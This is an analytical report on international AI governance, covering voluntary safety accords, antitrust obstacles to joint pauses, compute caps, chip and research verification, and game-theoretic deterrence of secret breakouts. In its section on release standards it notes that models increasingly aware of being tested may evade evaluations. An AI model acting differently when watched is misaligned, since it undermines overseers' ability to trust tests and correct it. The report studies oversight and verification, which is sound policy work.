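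Governments and companies had also agreed to define common thresholds at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that meeting "went the other way", according to TVC News. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that participating organisations had to present company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Each developer therefore still decides for itself when a model is too dangerous, and two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same model while both claiming to have kept their commitments.

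### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. His most concrete proposal is that frontier developers give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this whether or not other developers did. ABC News reports that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

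Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), but the post did not commit xAI to anything. The essay is one man's proposal and has no signatories, so the only commitments are the two companies' separate promises on evaluators. If either company later dismisses the evaluators, it will face embarrassment but no formal penalty.

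A developer can admit evaluators on its own because it would lose little business by doing so. It could lose a great deal by slowing down, and Amodei wants the leading developers to do that together, with help from the United States and other democratic governments. They would set common safety standards and limit the pace of unchecked AI development.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's request that the US government loosen antitrust rules for this purpose. He called it a red flag and said that a few companies in Silicon Valley should not set the bar and then "pull up the ladder behind them". Gomez competes with those companies, but his concern is reasonable, because a rule that requires a large compliance department might put a small rival out of business while costing Google very little.

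Amodei also wants democracies to negotiate with authoritarian governments, and he ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. He considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on. A "speed limit" on AI systems that can develop better versions of themselves would be the hardest.

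Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. But those treaties capped two arsenals of roughly similar strength. A speed limit that applied equally to the United States and China would tend to preserve the American lead, and Beijing has already rejected Amodei's terms for preserving it.

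### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and two executives of the data company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Google and Meta were the only signatories among the five American companies that owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

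The one-page text asks each company for what it calls four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- Internal controls must monitor models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team must check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
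- An independent external auditor or evaluator must assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board must receive reports from all of these people.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. None of this limits how large, capable or fast-improving a model may be.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and will presumably pay it. The auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intended, so weak controls could pass. No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

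Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement carried by The Standard. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards for the controls they will check.

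### The Paris call

Macron brought together about fifty people in Paris and by video on 9 November 2026. They included the leaders of eight other countries, Scott Bessent and executives from seven AI companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

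Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) includes the official list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office. The signatories are six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil-society groups (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri).

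Global News lists Japan among the states that endorsed the text, but Japan is not on the official list. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting and stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The leaders of Britain and Sierra Leone also took part without signing. Macron therefore overstated the support when he claimed to have secured commitments "from everyone", as quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

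BetaKit points out that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies on both this list and the White House list. No Chinese developer is on either list, although Zhipu AI had signed in Seoul. Some of the ten companies are far from the frontier of general-purpose AI. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs is best known for generating images.

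Signatory developers promised to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build ways to interrupt the models. Governments, developers and researchers would create a common framework for evaluations, covering loss of control as well as cyber, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also agreed to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, and to study whether to set up a special mechanism for international cooperation.

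Unlike the White House accord, the Paris call also gives governments tasks. They plan to open confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. They also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The liability promise may matter more than anything else in the text if governments keep it, because a developer that expects to pay for an accident abroad has a financial reason to prevent it.

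Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's communiqué. An American order like the one in June could also prevent foreign experts from evaluating the most important American models.

| | Amodei's plan | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies committed | Anthropic and OpenAI, to outside evaluators only | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
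| Governments committed | None | The United States signed, but the duties fall on companies | Six, not including the United States or China |
| Outside check | Evaluators working inside the company | An auditor hired by each company | Independent experts and a public repository of results |
| Limit on speed | Proposed, not agreed | None | None |
| Formal penalty | None | None | None |

### "We will if they do"

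No company in the table has promised to slow down, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. A conditional commitment reduces this risk, because the company promises to slow down only for as long as its rivals do.

Such a promise can change what a rival has to gain by racing. Let *a*, *b* and *c* again be the values of mutual restraint, racing alone and a mutual race, this time to the rival. Suppose that if the rival cheats, the other company finds out in time with probability *q* and starts racing too. The rival then does better by keeping the agreement when *a* > *qc* + (1 − *q*)*b*, which means

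*q* > (*b* − *a*) / (*b* − *c*).

If mutual restraint is worth 6 to each company, racing alone 10 and a mutual race 2, a company does better by keeping the agreement only if the chance that cheating is discovered exceeds one half. A company that can't see what its rival is training is unlikely to discover cheating, so its threat to resume racing won't deter the rival. It may also wrongly accuse a rival that has kept its word and restart the race by mistake. The trigger for a conditional commitment therefore has to be something all the parties can observe.

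Two companies that each promise to pause once the other has paused may both wait forever. They can avoid this by each promising to pause on 1 March if the other has signed the same promise by then. Both will then know whether they have to pause. A signature, a new law and an auditor's published finding that a model has failed a test are all easy to observe. It is much harder to tell whether a rival has stopped training, and companies would need inspectors or monitoring equipment to find out.

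OpenAI's charter has an example of a poor trigger. In what Felstead calls the Assist Clause, the company promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It doesn't define a safety-conscious project or say who estimates the chance, so OpenAI could decide that a rival wasn't careful enough, and nobody could prove it had broken its word.

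In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The pause depended on tests of Anthropic's own models, which the company ran itself but whose results it could show to outsiders. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

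There is a serious argument for the change. If the most careful developer stops while the others continue, a less careful one may take its place at the frontier, and the world may be no safer. But a "significant lead" is a bad condition for a pause. Estimates of the American lead over China already range from three months to two years, and companies know even less about each other's unreleased models. Nor can any developer meet the condition in a close race, when the incentive to cut corners is strongest and a pause would be most useful. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would ever have to pause.

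The joint slowdown that Amodei proposed seven months later would deal with this, but American law makes such a promise risky.

### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff first has to prove that two or more companies made an agreement. In most cases, the court then applies the rule of reason, weighing the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. But courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal in themselves, and don't hear the companies' justifications.

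A joint pause looks very much like a restriction on output, since developers would agree to do less research and release fewer models. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn it automatically. Courts sometimes make exceptions where they have little experience of an arrangement, or where the product could not exist without some agreement between rivals. The Supreme Court made such an exception in 1984 for college football, which needs common rules, but it still struck down the television restrictions at issue.

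Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. It held that a defendant could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Developers would be making a similar argument about a race to build AI.

A unilateral pause is legally safer because it involves no agreement. If Anthropic stops a training run for its own reasons and Google later does the same, their similar behaviour alone doesn't break Section 1. Felstead applies this distinction to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, which has four versions. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and similar models, and other developers pause too when they hear about the result. They resume work only after putting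 safeguards in place.

| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | They have signed a contract with each other | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | Each has promised the same auditor to pause if any developer's model fails | Present, though the companies would have a better defence |
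| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires it | None |

Conditional commitments can be hard to classify as either a unilateral pause or an agreement. A chief executive might announce that his company will pause if two named rivals do. If both then pause, a plaintiff could argue that they accepted his offer. He could face legal action even if they ignored him. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for describing on an earnings call the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The company settled. A safer promise would depend on an event that rivals don't control, such as a government finding or a new law.

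Much other cooperation is less risky. Developers can usually test each other's models or share safety methods, as long as they don't also exchange release dates and prices. Felstead warns that even well-meant agreements can be illegal. If two developers agreed on a minimum price for their safest models so that both could afford safety research, for example, a court would probably treat this as ordinary price-fixing.

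Companies would be best protected from antitrust claims if a law required the pause. They may lobby for one together, because American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government from such claims. Congress could instead exempt a defined kind of safety agreement from antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit the damages they face. It would help with joint safety testing, but it probably wouldn't cover a pause, because it excludes most agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture.

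The executive branch can act faster but offers less protection. The Justice Department can tell companies in writing that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan. The two federal agencies could also issue new guidance on cooperation between competitors to replace the guidelines they withdrew in 2024. Neither step would stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses. American approval would not protect the companies from competition authorities in Europe or China. The governments that signed the Paris call could not excuse Anthropic and OpenAI from American law.

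Altman says OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it works on safety. This is true of evaluators, internal controls and any pause OpenAI decides on by itself, but not of the joint slowdown Amodei wants. An exemption for the slowdown could meet some of Gomez's concerns if it expired after a fixed period, gave smaller developers a part in writing the standards, and required a government official to attend whenever the companies met.

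### Whether voluntary terms have any force

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the Paris call. But he thinks it will fail, because no regulator will follow up and voluntary standards for AI companies haven't worked before. The record since Seoul largely supports him. The promised common thresholds never appeared, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause after deciding that the drawbacks of keeping it could be too great. Voluntary terms may also do harm by giving governments an excuse not to legislate.

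Supporters reply that voluntary terms build habits and evidence that later laws can use. Zuckerberg called the White House accord a starting point for standards across the industry, and its text says that turning its measures into law may make sense. Several developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily after the Seoul summit when California required the largest developers to do so in September 2025. The state might have passed that law anyway, but it was easier to require a document that companies already knew how to write.

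Voluntary promises can also have legal consequences. The FTC can act against a company that deceives the public about its safety practices, and once Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, investors will be able to sue over misleading statements. But this gives company lawyers a reason to keep promises vague, for example by writing that the company "will aim to" have a board committee meet instead of that it "will".

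Voluntary terms work best where compliance is easy and companies benefit from each other's compliance, as with incident warnings and common test formats. They are unlikely to produce a pause, because a developer that paused could lose its place at the frontier. The White House deadlines will show whether companies keep the easier kind of promise. In January 2027 journalists can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is and what that auditor is allowed to see. A company that won't answer will face no penalty, but Congress will have a better idea of whether it needs to pass a law.

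## What an agreement would limit and how compliance would be checked

The White House accord and the Paris call ask companies to test their models and admit outside experts, but neither limits what the companies may build. An agreement between states could require as little as shared test methods or as much as a halt to frontier development. Stricter terms usually give a state more to gain from cheating, so its rivals need better evidence that it is complying.

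### From shared tests to a full halt

| Obligation | What a party gives up | What the others need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Share test methods | Some know-how | Only the methods |
| Ban particular uses | A military or intelligence option | Conduct inside armies and spy agencies |
| Common release standards | Time and some sales | Test results, and proof that the model on sale is the one that passed |
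| Cap on training compute | Larger models | Where the chips are and what they run |
| Restrict research | Better algorithms and training data | What researchers and AI systems are working on |
| Full halt | Any chance of winning the race | Chips, research and any secret project |

Sharing test methods needs no inspectors, because the other side can try the methods itself. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States and China would both benefit from sharing them. Chinese researchers have been inventive with far less computing power, and Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system in which developers must register and test their models. As in Singer's proposal, the exchange would exclude dangerous biological knowledge. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns more generally that cooperation between rivals carries risks.

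Limits on use can be easy to accept, as the Lima statement on nuclear weapons was, but they are very hard to check, because no state will let a rival inspect its nuclear command system. Such promises work best where each side would behave well even without them.

Under common release standards, every developer would have to pass the same tests before selling a model. But a company or an army can use a dangerous model without releasing it. Test results are also weaker evidence than they look. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that evaluators have no robust way to test models that are increasingly aware of being tested.

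A cap on training compute applies earlier, before anyone has a dangerous model. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so drafters use the amount of computation as a proxy for them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a milder rule, under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size but could still carry it out. The rule would give warning of large runs, much as the US-China incident channel should give warning of accidents. Daley thinks the two states are most likely to accept it if neither expects a lead to last.

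Any limit on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, so the cap would have to fall a hundredfold to keep the same effect. A lasting cap therefore needs restrictions on research too. A full halt combines a compute cap with research restrictions, though it can still let people use existing models.

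### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they say may take decades.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Requiring both countries' consent protects each from being outvoted, but it also lets a state that benefits from an outdated limit keep it in place, which matters if algorithms are improving quickly.

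The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would then both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

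Existing models would stay in use, since nobody can recall weights already published on the internet, but developers could train them further only up to 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could also make exceptions, even above the main limit, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe. These exceptions make the treaty easier to accept but invite disputes. A large model trained for medicine may also gain capabilities outside medicine, and in the monitored range either government's inspector could block the other country's project for commercial reasons while citing safety.

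Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist could therefore keep a small cluster but couldn't do much banned training on it.

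Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Companies would keep their hardware, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could limit how many the world produces each year.

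The research rules would apply to people as well as sites. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, citizens and companies of member states could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research anywhere, even in countries outside the treaty. Former AI developers would get funded jobs in safer fields, partly to make it more expensive for states outside the treaty to hire them.

Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that these measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them then, but less so if they waited. They admit that the United States would lose its lead, that sensitive information might leak, and that the political will doesn't exist. Inspectors' access may be the hardest term for Beijing. The treaty requires developers to show inspectors their code and data and to hand over copies of the model on request, which Chatham House thinks China can't accept. One suggestion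 is therefore to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the limits later.

### Plan A and Belfield's agency

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, also proposes a deal between the United States and China, but it would let AI develop much further. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, it would delay superintelligence until 2040 while many companies and countries catch up with the frontier. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a schedule of rapid growth in the early 2030s, followed by a pause mid-decade, once models match human geniuses, so that researchers can work on controlling them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than how much effort goes into safety and how much extra cost developers can bear for it.

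Plan A and the MIRI treaty differ most over new algorithms. MIRI would ban research that makes frontier models more capable. Under Plan A, companies could do the research but would have to publish it, and an international consortium would decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that published but forbidden techniques would accumulate, and that a state that broke the agreement could adopt them all almost at once. Forethought thinks a secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week. MIRI's ban would leave fewer such techniques available, but inspectors would have to establish that nobody was looking for them, a problem Plan A avoids much of by allowing the research.

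Scher and colleagues are right that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips. If that means 98.5% of the world's total, about 257,000 H100-equivalents would go untracked, based on Stanford HAI's estimate of 17.1 million. A tenth of those, running together at half speed, would pass the MIRI treaty's limit in about eleven hours. Untracked chips would probably be scattered, though, and a cluster of that size would be fairly easy to find.

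Under the institutions Belfield proposes, each government would regulate its own developers without capping training. Developers would have to assess the risks before a frontier training run, protect the weights from theft, report how they use large data centres and pass independent tests before release. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would also promote research and spread the benefits. It would issue the certificates that states need to import advanced chips under Belfield's chip agreement. Extra scrutiny would begin at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the MIRI treaty bans training. Belfield expects the threshold for scrutiny to rise as models grow.

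| | MIRI draft treaty | Plan A | Belfield's institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Continues under joint rules, with a pause in the mid-2030s | Allowed after a risk assessment |
| New algorithms | Banned if they advance frontier AI | Published, but dangerous ones barred from use | Outside the compute thresholds |
| Chips | Declared in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | 98.5% tracked | Registry, then random audits |
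| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto | A consortium | National regulators, monitored by an agency |

Belfield's 2024 plan was to build on what governments were already doing. The agency would grow out of the national AI safety institutes and the AI summits, and would try out inspections only in its last stage. Since then, Trump has revoked the American reporting rules, and governments at the Paris summit failed to agree on common thresholds. The chip agreement has lost less of what it would build on, because the United States already licenses exports of advanced chips. The United States could add serial numbers and a registry without waiting for an agency, but it couldn't impose them on chips that China makes for itself.

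### Checking the chips

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. Inspectors would begin with hardware, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that use a lot of power and are made in only a few factories.

Each state would first declare its chips, giving the type, number, location and, where possible, serial numbers. This requires no new technology, because governments can order owners to report their clusters and can then check those reports against sales records. The United States and China do not exchange such lists today.

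Inspectors would then check the declared chip counts against production records. If manufacturers' records showed that a million chips went to a country, and the country declared 930,000 and proved that it had destroyed 20,000, it would have to explain the other 50,000. This check is possible because the supply chain is concentrated, so the records of Nvidia, TSMC and a few memory makers cover most AI chips. The main gap is chips made by Chinese companies. Nvidia's records don't cover these, so American officials would need access to Chinese factories to check how many were made.

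Inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the declared chips are there. Such visits have plenty of precedent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms as perhaps the closest comparable agreement, and the treaty's parties carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. The United States and China would have to agree on access, but their inspectors could start with existing methods.

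Confirming what the chips are doing is much harder. A missile has one use, but the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a banned model in the afternoon. Power use and memory traffic may help inspectors tell training from running a finished model, but they are less useful for telling a forbidden experiment from a permitted one. Belfield mentions a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply would suggest that a chip is busy with undeclared work, but the auditor would not learn what it was computing.

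Better verification tools would be built into the chips. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and less secure ones a few months. Those estimates were over a year old when Scher and colleagues wrote, and they knew of no significant progress since. If inspectors were already tracking the chips, adding such mechanisms to existing hardware might take one or two years. Plan A also allows one to two years for its verification technology.

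AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments needn't wait, and proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier developers. They could question employees and would have read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of computer use, most of which developers already keep. Inspectors could use these records to enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work unsupervised. The method would probably expose an otherwise law-abiding company that cut corners. It is less certain how well it would work if a company's own government helped it deceive the inspectors, because no rival states have tried the method with AI.

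Finally, inspectors would have to look for undeclared sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power consumption, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think finding a site with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents is therefore well below what anyone can reliably detect from outside. At sites too small to detect this way, enforcement would depend on domestic police, financial records and informers.

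A state that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, and MIRI proposes that inspectors could arrive within 24 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever done so. Gan finds that cooperation can last only while each country's gain from it is at least as large as the cost of monitoring closely enough to discourage a secret advance.

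### Why research is harder to check

A better training algorithm may fit on a few pages, which would make it harder to detect than a data centre. Scher cites work by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. The MIRI treaty would let anyone keep twice that many undeclared, so a team could do much of the banned research on chips it was allowed to own. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters.

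Inspectors can count chips without knowing what the owner intends, but to decide whether an experiment is legal, they would have to predict what it might lead to. Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should ban, but no verification system could start without an answer.

Several facts make restricting AI research more manageable. The people able to advance frontier AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to know who most of them are. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. If research became a crime, most companies and investors would leave the field. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

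One of the more promising checks relies on the need for larger tests. A secret team might develop a new method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit the method, and most large clusters would be under inspection. Inspectors could therefore review the code of every substantial training run for unfamiliar methods. They would not catch a state with its own large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

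His paper lists 28 mechanisms, grouped by whether they target secret projects, declared organisations, declared chips or the spread of dangerous knowledge. That number overstates the options for verification, because five of the entries, such as educating researchers about the rules, aren't verification in the usual sense. Others are weak. For example, employees can sign statements that their company does no banned research, but a competent cheat would have them lie.

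Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work immediately, whereas monitoring how chips are used still needs a lot of research. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the best ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the whistleblower's family.

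Automation may soon weaken the methods that depend on people. A secret project now needs human experts, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI systems can do most of the research, it will need only chips and a capable model, leaving no experts for inspectors to interview. Close surveillance of AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of scientists. A government could abuse the methods aimed at people, using the same searches and monitoring software to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

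### Transparency and security

Better inspection does not always make an agreement easier to reach. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why with a model of two states, one of which may secretly arm while the other watches. The first state can open itself to monitoring, or stay closed and leave its rival to rely on spies and satellites. Opening up makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also show the rival where to strike and what else the state can do.

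Inspections under an agreement must therefore reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman show that in some cases no level of openness meets both conditions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state will sign only if it has at least a 60% chance of detecting a violation within a year, and that its rival will accept losing at most 10 points of military security.

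| Method | Chance of detection | Security loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Satellites and spies | 20% | 2 |
| Visits to data centres | 50% | 8 |
| Full access to records and code | 90% | 25 |

The states can't agree on any of these methods, although both want the deal and neither plans to cheat. They could agree on a device that detected 70% of violations at a loss of 9.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended. Between the world wars, the great powers' most successful agreement limited large warships, which each side could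 count by spying, without inspections.

AI computing is harder to monitor than warships but easier than an ordinary laboratory. Large data centres are easy to see, but Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the military. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading developer works. A state that feels threatened will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves its rival less certain of its compliance and likely to demand more access.

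New technology may not end this cycle. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage, which sometimes makes arms control harder. For example, an AI model that finds signs of banned training in a data centre's records can also find signs of other things, and a state could keep the records to analyse later with a better model.

### Ways to reveal less

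One remedy is to let inspectors learn whether a rule has been broken and as little else as possible. Daley calls this "filterability". The parties would decide in advance what each check may reveal, test what else it leaks when repeated, and limit how long anyone keeps the data. The inspected state would get a record of everything collected. Researchers have reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley cautions that this doesn't show a whole inspection system would withstand a hostile state.

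An AI reviewer could do some of this filtering. In Scher's version, it would read a developer's code and tell the human inspectors only that a program contains a new training algorithm, without describing the algorithm. To trust the reviewer, both governments would need proof that it had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it or built it to favour one side.

States could also keep their secrets separate from what inspectors may see. Under the MIRI treaty, states would keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can, and inspectors could not take data away from training sites. If a state also closed its military data centres to inspection, it would protect its secrets but create an obvious place to cheat.

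AI Frontiers would accept the exposure that inspections bring. It argues that rival states can already steal most of what inspectors would see, because employees change jobs and talk, and developers' security is poor. This is partly right, but an inspector with access to every log could learn how the methods fit together, while a thief gets only fragments. The developer with the better methods would lose more, and the US government regards the American lead as a safety measure. The methods would be less useful during a slowdown, whether stolen or shared, because neither side could use them freely, but if the agreement collapsed, both sides could use everything they had learned.

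Plan A's requirement to publish research would remove many of the secrets that inspectors might expose. But it would also reveal those secrets to countries and groups outside the agreement, and it wouldn't cover military uses of the same chips.

The parties will still have to decide how much uncertainty about compliance they will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Daley notes that both numbers were political judgments rather than the result of a technical calculation. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors. The United States and China could similarly limit only the largest AI training runs, which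 are the easiest to detect, and leave research unrestricted. Such an agreement would be easier to sign, but if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, its limits would restrain AI development less every year.

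## Deterring a secret breakout during a pause

Inspectors will miss some violations, so a pause in frontier AI can last only if neither side thinks a secret advance is worth the risk. An advance beyond the agreed limit is called a breakout, and the response window is the time the other side has to respond before the breakout becomes decisive. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. In his model, the response window shrinks as the pause continues, until the monitoring needed to deter a breakout would cost the two countries more than they gain from pausing.

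### Four outcomes and their payoffs

Each country either pauses or advances, and both continue their safety research during a pause. Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to control over the technology. A country that advances while the other pauses gets all of the control, and if both make the same choice, each gets half. To calculate each payoff, Gan multiplies the value a country would keep by its chance of avoiding a catastrophe, then subtracts its costs.

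| Outcome for one country | Value if it survives | Chance of catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout: it advances, its rival pauses | 5 | 20% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Mutual restraint: both pause | 3 | 10% | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Race: both advance | 3 | 40% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses, its rival advances | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by advancing whether its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6), so without monitoring both countries race. If both paused instead, each would gain 1.5, with 0.9 coming from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saving on development.

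A country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme and race, which reduces its rival's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the country itself gets a higher payoff from racing (1.0) than from waiting (0.6).

### Monitoring that deters and that both will pay for

The follower will comply if the leader's chance of discovering a breakout in time is above (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. This is the same test that applies to a company's conditional promise to slow down.

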